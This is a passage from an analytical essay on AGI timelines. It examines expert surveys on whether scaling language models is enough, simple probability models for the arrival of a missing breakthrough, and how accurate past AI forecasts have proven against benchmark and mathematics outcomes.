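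Rossi thinks the survey supports hybrid systems. In *Beyond big models*, an article published by IBM, she tells Brodsky about a system in which a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense. IBM has a research project on combining the two, so she has a stake in the question as well as expertise. Her example also shows that what needs to be added to language models could be modest. They already use calculators, code and proof checkers, and many people would regard better use of such tools as an improvement to current approaches. The report's chapter on reasoning leaves open whether AGI will need a breakthrough beyond language models and traditional symbolic methods.

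### What the LEAP panel thinks is missing

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Unlike AAAI's question, this one specified a date, and the panelists had seen another year of progress. The institute's summary of the results gives the panel's dates for AGI but not its answers to this question. Those answers would need careful interpretation, because a shortage of electricity or a new law could block AGI by 2040 just as a missing idea could.

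The panel's written explanations from an earlier survey contain more on the path to AGI. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel what percentage of LEAP's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven weaknesses was a serious limitation of the best AI systems. As with the scenario question, the answers are forecasts of how experts would vote, not probabilities that each weakness will be a serious limitation.

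| Weakness | Median expert's forecast of the share calling it serious | Middle half of experts' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Limited ability to generalize | 50% | |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

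Metacognition here means a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge, so that it can correct itself, hand a problem to someone else or identify which skill to learn next.

Panelists disagreed strongly about whether scaling and better post-training would overcome these weaknesses. One optimist thought reasoning, memory and embodiment would all improve with "more computing power, more parameters, and more data". Pessimists often replied that the weaknesses were connected and that fixing them would take "entirely new architectures".

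But the pessimists thought some problems could be solved without a new architecture. For robots, they mainly complained of a shortage of data, because someone has to put robots into real homes and factories to collect it. Many panelists thought collaboration between AI systems was a matter of common standards. Panelists also agreed fairly widely that memory was solvable, though some doubted that a model would soon work on something for years as a human expert does. These problems are hard, but money and engineering could plausibly solve them.

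Panelists who called for a new idea focused on three other weaknesses. Many panelists named metacognition and continual learning as the core unsolved problem, and one wrote, "I don't know how to solve this with RL [reinforcement learning]". Some thought poor generalization was inherent in the architecture. On reasoning, pessimists expected AI to become superhuman in closed domains such as mathematics and programming, but thought informal reasoning about the messy open world would probably need an architectural breakthrough.

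In the same survey, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems. Experts gave this a 20% chance by 2030. Most of those with high forecasts thought incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially alongside proof-checking software and human mathematicians. Many with low forecasts argued that the current paradigm fundamentally couldn't do it, and several wanted systems that combined neural and symbolic methods.

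About a year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). This is strong evidence that language models can do original mathematics. Supporters of hybrid systems can point out that a symbolic program checked the proof, and those who worry about the open world can point out that few jobs come with an automatic check. But the panelists who thought mathematics itself would need an entirely new architecture can no longer use it as their example.

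The explanations don't show how many panelists think scaling is enough, because nobody asked them directly and the institute reports what "many" or "several" of them wrote without giving counts.

The LEAP panel's forecasts suggest that people on both sides are unsure. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in those forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If AAAI's respondents were similar, many of the 76% were leaning towards "unlikely" without much confidence.

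### Other questions about the path

When Müller and Bostrom ran their poll in 2012 and 2013, deep learning had only just begun to win competitions. Respondents most often chose cognitive science (47.9%) as a research approach that would contribute most to human-level AI, followed by algorithms from computational neuroscience and "integrated cognitive architectures", which combine several mental abilities in one design (42.0% each). All three ranked above neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which companies later scaled up.

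The respondents clearly didn't foresee how far neural networks would go with more hardware and data. They may still be right about AGI, since it hasn't arrived in the strict sense and cognitive science may yet supply what is missing. Their answers also varied by group. Whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer in detail) was chosen by 46% of respondents from the AGI conferences and by none from the list of most-cited AI authors.

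More recent surveys have mostly covered topics other than whether scaling is enough. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024, nearly nine times as many as AAAI did, mainly about risks, benefits and responsibilities. They compare people with different views on whether AGI is inevitable, which is a separate question from when or how it will be built. They also review two other large surveys of AI scientists and experts, both of which focused on attitudes to the technology.

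O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions because they think it hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. On this point they favour AAAI's survey over AI Impacts', since AAAI asked scientists to reflect on their own field. But an answer about whether scaling will yield AGI is also a prediction. AAAI asked for it in words instead of numbers, which made the answers easier to give but harder to check. Its headline figure of 76% hides as much uncertainty as a median date does.

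*Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), from the Computing Community Consortium in the United States, draws on round-table discussions about where the field should go, held with AAAI Fellows in February and March 2025 and then with other AI researchers. Discussions can bring out reasons that a tick-box survey misses, but the report presents the resulting ideas as its authors' own, so it can't be used as a second poll.

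### Has anyone asked twice?

No organisation appears to have asked the same population the same question about scaling twice. AAAI returned to the subject in December 2025, but with a video discussion between Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, moderated by Rossi. LEAP is well placed to repeat a scaling question because it keeps surveying the same people, but the first question it repeated, in spring 2026, was about AI's effect on society by 2040.

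A single survey can't show whether doubts about scaling are growing, though TechSpot and Brodsky both reported AAAI's result as a sign of "growing skepticism". Such doubts may have been even more common in 2020, when language models could do far less, and may have become more or less common since AAAI's survey.

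## If a new idea is needed, how much later does AGI come?

Needing a new idea could delay AGI by a few years or by many decades. The delay depends mostly on how soon somebody finds the idea, which nobody can reliably forecast. But simple arithmetic shows how a researcher can doubt scaling, as 76% of those who answered AAAI's question did, and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

The chance of AGI by a given year combines two routes:

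chance of AGI by that year = s × A + (1 − s) × B

Here s is the chance that scaling, in the broad sense, is enough for AGI. A is the chance that, if scaling is enough, it produces AGI by that year. B is the chance that, if scaling isn't enough, somebody finds the missing idea and turns it into AGI by that year. People who argue about scaling are arguing about s, but if someone thinks s is low, their forecast date for AGI depends mostly on B.

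### Nine more years

In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed estimating B with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will typically last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for another idea as large is nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an idea as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five.

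These figures assume that today is a random moment in the gap between two big ideas, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Let T be the years since the last big idea. The next one arrives within t years only if the whole gap is no longer than T + t, which means that at least T / (T + t) of it has already passed. The chance of that is:

P(wait ≤ t) = 1 − T / (T + t) = t / (T + t)

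With T = 9, the chance that the wait ends within three years is 3/12, or 25%, and the chance that it ends within nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the wait lasts more than 81 years.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance of AGI by 2035. She sets s at 0.25 (an illustrative figure, not a survey result) and A at 0.8, and she thinks developers would need three years to exploit a new idea. Somebody therefore has to find it by 2032, six years from now. With T = 9, B is 6/15, or 0.4, and the total is:

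0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 50%

She thinks scaling will probably fail, but she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. Ines, the invented forecaster from earlier, gives scaling a 20% chance of succeeding and AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. With the same A and the same three years, the formula gives 51% for 2036, so Ines's two opinions are consistent.

The total depends heavily on T. If the forecaster counts from 1956, when AI research began as a field, T is 70, so B falls to 6/76 (about 0.08) and the total falls to 26%. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2035 for other values of s.

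| Chance that scaling is enough (s) | Counting from the transformer (T = 9) | Counting from 1956 (T = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 8% |
| 25% | 50% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 44% |
| 75% | 70% | 62% |

The effect of s depends on the gap between A and B. Being wrong about scaling doesn't delay AGI much if big ideas come quickly, but if they come once in a lifetime, when AGI arrives depends almost entirely on whether scaling works.

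### Which clock to use

Alexander counts from recent breakthroughs because he expects AGI to share most of its design with today's models. He reasons that the human brain is a neural network, so AGI probably will be too, and he thinks deep learning is a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns. In his reading, Yann LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Someone who thinks the missing idea is as large as deep learning would use T = 16, which makes B 27% and the 2035 total 40%.

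A sceptic could object that the rule forecasts the next big idea, which may not be the one AGI needs. In 2029, researchers might invent something as important as the transformer that makes models much cheaper but leaves them just as bad at learning from experience. The sceptic would rather count the years people have spent looking for an idea good enough for AGI without finding one, so 70 is a serious choice for T.

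There is also a way to use more of the history. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, reach the same formula by a different route and extend it to several past successes. If the count starts at the first success and there have been S successes in the T years since, including that first one, then:

chance of no further success within t years = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Three successes in 59 years give a 25% chance of another by 2032, and a 39% chance of AGI by 2035. These estimates seem a fairer reading of the record than either extreme, though they still depend on a judgment about which ideas were big enough to count.

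Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule overestimates probabilities when there is good reason to expect a long wait and people have been watching for only a short time, as they have here (nine years).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the same formula as a way to predict how long anything will last, from Broadway plays to the human species. *Predicting future duration from present age*, by the physicist Carlton Caves (2008), raises a more basic objection, showing that being at a random moment doesn't by itself justify such predictions. A forecast based on something's age also depends on how long you already thought such things usually last, and Gott's formula is right only for one particular prior belief. Caves would use it only for something with "no identifiable time scales".

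Gott's rule can leave out relevant facts, such as how many teams are competing for a title. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, so the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving each of the 30 clubs an equal chance every year would have made it 26%. The White Sox did win in 2005, though that one result proves little.

Alexander partly agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process. We may be close to that ignorance about the next big idea in AI, but then the forecast should be vague too. With T = 9 years, Gott's 95% range for the wait runs from 12 weeks to 351 years.

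Even with T = 70, Alexander's formula may overstate the chance of AGI arriving soon. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated that chance using only the amount of effort put into AI since 1956 and the fact that it hadn't yet succeeded. Laplace's rule, which is nearly the same as Alexander's formula here, gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. Davidson rejects this because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the field's first year. A more plausible starting assumption gives about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

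Those figures deliberately leave out everything AI can do now, so they are too low as a forecast. They are more useful for showing that calendar years are a poor measure of effort. Davidson's central estimate is 4% when he counts only calendar years, 8% when he counts the years of work researchers put in, and 15% when he counts computing power. The last two are higher because research work and computing power have grown so quickly. The field has done much of its searching recently, so treating 1965 and 2025 as equal makes the next idea look further off than it is.

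### One idea or six

Lindy's law gives an early date only if one more idea is enough. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that basic research has yet to solve: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested subtasks), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how inefficiently machines can learn. It studied 971,000 human games, or about 18.5 years of continuous play, and then needed 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top rank.

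If each of the six problems needs its own idea as big as the transformer, and each has an independent 40% chance of being solved by 2032, the chance of solving all six is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. The total chance of AGI by 2035 then drops to just over 20%, nearly all of it from the chance that scaling alone works. If AGI needs two such ideas, the chance of finding both is 16% and the total is 32%.

The problems probably aren't separate, though. A system that generalizes well should need fewer examples, and Bouchard links AlphaStar's reliance on human games to its difficulty with hierarchical planning. One idea could solve several of the six problems, and ordinary engineering might solve others. Davidson modelled AGI as requiring researchers to achieve several goals. This greatly lowered the estimated probability of AGI in the field's first decades but hardly changed the estimate for 2036, because researchers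 may already have achieved some of the goals.

### How fast could a new idea become AGI?

Five years passed between the transformer's invention and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks a new idea would take less time to exploit, because companies spent most of those five years scaling up, and the data centers now exist. In the example for 2035, the time needed to exploit the idea matters less than T. If it takes five years instead of three, the total falls from 50% to 43%, and if it takes one year, the total rises to 55%.

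Bouchard (2025) thinks AGI would take much longer. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* puts the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, and compares this to the chance of Jill Stein, the Green Party's candidate in 2024, winning the US presidency. The paper uses a strict definition, under which AGI must match people in how little data it needs, how reliable and creative it is, and how well it adapts to new situations. One reader objected that a system could automate all human work while needing more data than people do.

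Bouchard argued, in part, that language models couldn't do much that was new. They had yet to make a scientific discovery, and Bouchard expected them to fail at an unfamiliar video game. Within a year, OpenAI's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem and mastered unfamiliar puzzle games. These results weaken the case against scaling, but they don't affect Bouchard's other claim, that even if somebody found the right new paradigm soon, it almost certainly wouldn't go from conception to AGI within seven years.

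Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed that claim in the comments. Byrnes also thinks language models will never become AGI, so the two were arguing only about B. Byrnes wrote that in 2018, when the language-model paradigm consisted of a paper or two, it would have sounded absurd to predict that within seven years it would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and pass PhD exams in every field, yet this happened. Byrnes would start from roughly even odds that a new paradigm could go from obscure papers to AGI in seven years, and would not have objected if Bouchard had said "less than 20%".

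Bouchard replied that those seven years had not produced AGI, so they don't show that seven years is enough. Other examples are slower. Deep learning took about four decades to get from backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust a network's weights, to AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew researchers' attention to deep learning. LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, and in 2024 said it would take "at least a decade and probably much more". Byrnes answered that inventors can also be too pessimistic about their own work. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was 50 years away, but he achieved it two years later.

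By the end, Bouchard had conceded that "extremely unlikely" was an intuition from watching the field, and declined to put a number on this step. Bouchard's 0.1% is hard to justify if AGI needs only one new idea, even on the sceptic's assumption that T = 70. The chance of finding that idea within three years is then about 4%, which leaves three more years to exploit it before 2032. If AGI needs two separate ideas, each with a 4% chance, the chance of finding both is about 0.2%. So Bouchard's figure depends on AGI needing several independent breakthroughs, or on every new paradigm taking longer than a few years to mature.

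Byrnes's own view is more extreme than the example from 2018. The human brain shows that a very different learning algorithm can do everything AGI must do, and Byrnes thinks this algorithm needs far less computing power than today's models. Byrnes expects that once researchers find something like it, they won't need giant data centers or years of refinement, and guesses that superintelligence would follow zero to two years after the new approach first did anything obviously impressive. The idea might already exist in a paper few people have read, in which case the time since the transformer was introduced is a poor guide to how soon AGI will come.

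Critics doubt that the brain's algorithm is simple enough to arrive nearly all at once. Neuroscientists have looked for it for a long time, and evolution may have built it from many special-purpose parts. On the forum, titotal added that engineers have tuned today's software to the current paradigm, so a new one would run into new bottlenecks. Byrnes replied that general tools carry over, as when software built for cloud computing before the deep learning boom later helped people train neural networks. Bouchard accepted this for general tools but doubted it for software designed specifically for deep learning.

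Byrnes argues persuasively that seven years isn't absurdly short. The case for two years or less is much weaker, because it depends on an undiscovered algorithm having the properties Byrnes expects.

### Multiplying ten steps to get 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) also reaches a very low number, but does so by listing everything that has to go right. It estimates the chance that by 2043 AI would be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

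| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
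| Economic depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives 0.4%. Their geometric mean is 58%, and it would have to be about 79% for the total to reach 10%.

Critics object that the steps aren't separate requirements. Unusually efficient algorithms would also make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needs, so success at one step makes success at others more likely. A strong result at one step can also make up for a weak one at another. For example, the chance that five random numbers add up to more than their expected total is 1 in 2, but requiring every one of them to be above average gives 1 in 32.

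Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. They admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds", but say that theirs allows for correlation because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. They expect that in a world on its way to AGI, companies would build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do today, but war and regulation would also be a greater danger because governments would feel threatened.

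Their result follows if the conditional probabilities are right. The lowest, 16%, depends heavily on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, uses 10¹⁵, which is at least 100,000 times lower. If that is closer to what AGI needs, the cost target is much easier to reach.

The definition also accounts for much of the low total. Dropping the robots and the mass production raises it from 0.4% to 1.4%, and dropping the cost limit as well raises it to 9%. The paper's first step, which is the closest to this section's question, gives a 60% chance that researchers will invent the necessary algorithms by 2043. The 0.4% therefore depends mostly on forecasts about cost, factories and politics, and much less on how long a missing idea would take to find.

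### How hard people and AI will look

Big ideas might get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which usually keeps the pace of discovery about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI now helps with the work, so he thinks the wait will be shorter than Lindy's law suggests. If AI doubled the pace of research, six calendar years would count as twelve. In the example, the chance of AGI by 2035 would rise from 50% to 63% with T = 9, and from 26% to 31% with T = 70.

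He also expects companies to search hardest for alternatives if scaling stalls. They would spend a few months trying the ones they already have, and progress would resume from where language models had stopped. Bouchard is less confident that there will be good alternatives to try, because funding for unusual ideas is scarce. Even Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has said it is hard to get money for fundamental AI research.

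AI may not speed up the search for a new idea much if researchers are mainly short of computing power for experiments. Erdil argued in April 2025 that shortages of computing power and real-world data would soon limit the gains from even a huge increase in research effort. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would be ten times faster for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

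A study of past progress offers some support. Several estimates collected in Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) imply that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance every six to eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where such gains came from. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Small experiments that removed important innovations one at a time accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations found in the literature added less than another tenfold.

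*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the research group's summary, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If the next big idea is like this, it could look unremarkable in a small experiment, and a thousand AI researchers without a large cluster might overlook it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cautions that the finding can support an argument for or against AI rapidly improving itself, depending on what else one assumes.

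The AI agents that solved the fluid-flow problem could check their proof without training anything, but someone may have to train a full-scale model to learn whether a new architecture beats the transformer at that scale.

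## How accurate have these forecasters been?

Nobody can score today's AGI forecasts yet, but the deadlines for some older ones have passed. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, more than a third of the computer scientists expected human-level computers within 50 years. More recent forecasters also predicted how AI would do on exams, programming tests and mathematical problems. Many of those results are now known, and AI progressed faster than most groups expected.

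### The 2022 tournament

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, revised their answers in teams, and competed for prizes for the best written arguments.

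Few of these forecasters gave forecasts for AGI itself. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports the median chance they gave that, by a given year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
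| AI experts only (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Another question used conditions much like those for general AI on Metaculus, but replaced the model car with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. In a follow-up survey, 78 superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the tournament's figure for 2050. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or a comparable transformation of the world, so the wording probably explains much of the difference.

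For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, because it can't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasters. Superforecasters did better at this, but Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage isn't much evidence that their AGI dates are better.

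The nearer-term questions can be used to test the forecasters' accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI's performance on tests. Three of the four used benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, the 57-subject exam in the Metaculus question; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes.

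| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models probably caused all four, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single outcome favors the experts by a factor of only two to four, whereas four independent outcomes would favor them by a factor of about 65.

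The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Their better results on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their field as well as knowledge of it.

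Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

### LEAP's forecasts for programming

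LEAP's panelists began forecasting three years later and had seen much more of what language models could do, but they still underestimated progress on some programming tests. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

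A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 led all of them together by just two. The forecast was still too low, because the question depends on the best score any model achieves, including a lucky one. But not everyone on the panel missed, since a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

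In spring 2026 the panel also forecast "time horizons", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models about 230 tasks from about 80 families (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

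chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours and an 80% chance of completing one that takes 3 hours, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

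When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The longest horizon had already risen by most of the amount that both groups expected over eight months.

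*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports new measurements that METR published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, the curve above with b = 1 puts the 80% horizon at about 10 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a projection from general benchmark scores that works out to about nine hours.

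Both figures are estimates, but they are far above the panel's 3.4 hours. They suggest that AI has already passed eight hours at 80% reliability. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

The panel could have done better by extending the trend. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. Task lengths in METR's original chart had doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the forecast would have been more than six hours.

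Long horizons are hard to measure, however, because the models now solve most of METR's older tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the fast early growth came from this easier range, but the horizons in LEAP's question are well beyond it.

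### The Millennium Prize problems

LEAP's most striking miss was in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

These are very close to the chances of anyone solving one, with or without AI. Many panelists with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert expected AI to make a large difference only later.

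OpenAI's solution to the fluid-flow problem, known as Navier–Stokes, came out on September 8, 2026. Live Science reported that month that it shows the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematician Terence Tao described a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that needs no outside force. The same month, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. AI had helped solve two of the six remaining problems within three months.

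An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone doesn't show that the median expert was badly calibrated. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. Many of those who gave high forecasts relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and roughly right about the date, though another company published first. Skeptics could cite a June 2025 statement by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems.

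Some low forecasts may have been about the award instead of the proof. The prize rules require at least two years to pass after publication, and many panelists thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also depends on publication, since it requires AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters' median date was December 2035. OpenAI's agents had found their solution within three months, but a journal still has to publish it.

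### Forecasters who expected AGI soon

People who expected faster progress made more accurate forecasts over a single year. AI Digest's open survey for 2025 attracted 421 people, mostly early in their careers, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
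|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
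| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were about right on benchmarks overall, though too low for cybersecurity and somewhat too high for software repairs. Most respondents had more recent information than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that 275 of the 413 people on its leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement.

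The forecasters' revenue estimates were much too low. Part of the error came from an outdated figure for OpenAI in the survey. But even tripling the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would come to see technology as the country's main problem.

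Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some people with short timelines did very well, including three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress. The three finished 10th, 16th and 41st, and their worst results came from expecting too much progress on software repairs and machine-learning research.

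### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' older surveys contain some of the largest errors in both directions. In 2016, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026, and GPT-4 could do so in 2023. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition only around 2050.

Other milestones took longer than forecast. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of *Angry Birds* by about 2019 and robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, but AI Impacts was still asking about both in its 2022 survey. Researchers had underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in some tasks that most people find easy.

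The 2023 respondents thought there was at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents can now do both, about two years ahead of that date. The error is smaller than the one for the Putnam competition, but the respondents were also forecasting only five years ahead.

### What benchmark accuracy shows about AGI dates

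A forecast of AGI based on benchmarks predicts when AI will reach a certain score and how long after that AGI will arrive. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to master every current benchmark by 2028, but one expects AGI in 2029 and the other in 2048. They will have equally good records on benchmarks until 2029, whichever of them is right about AGI.

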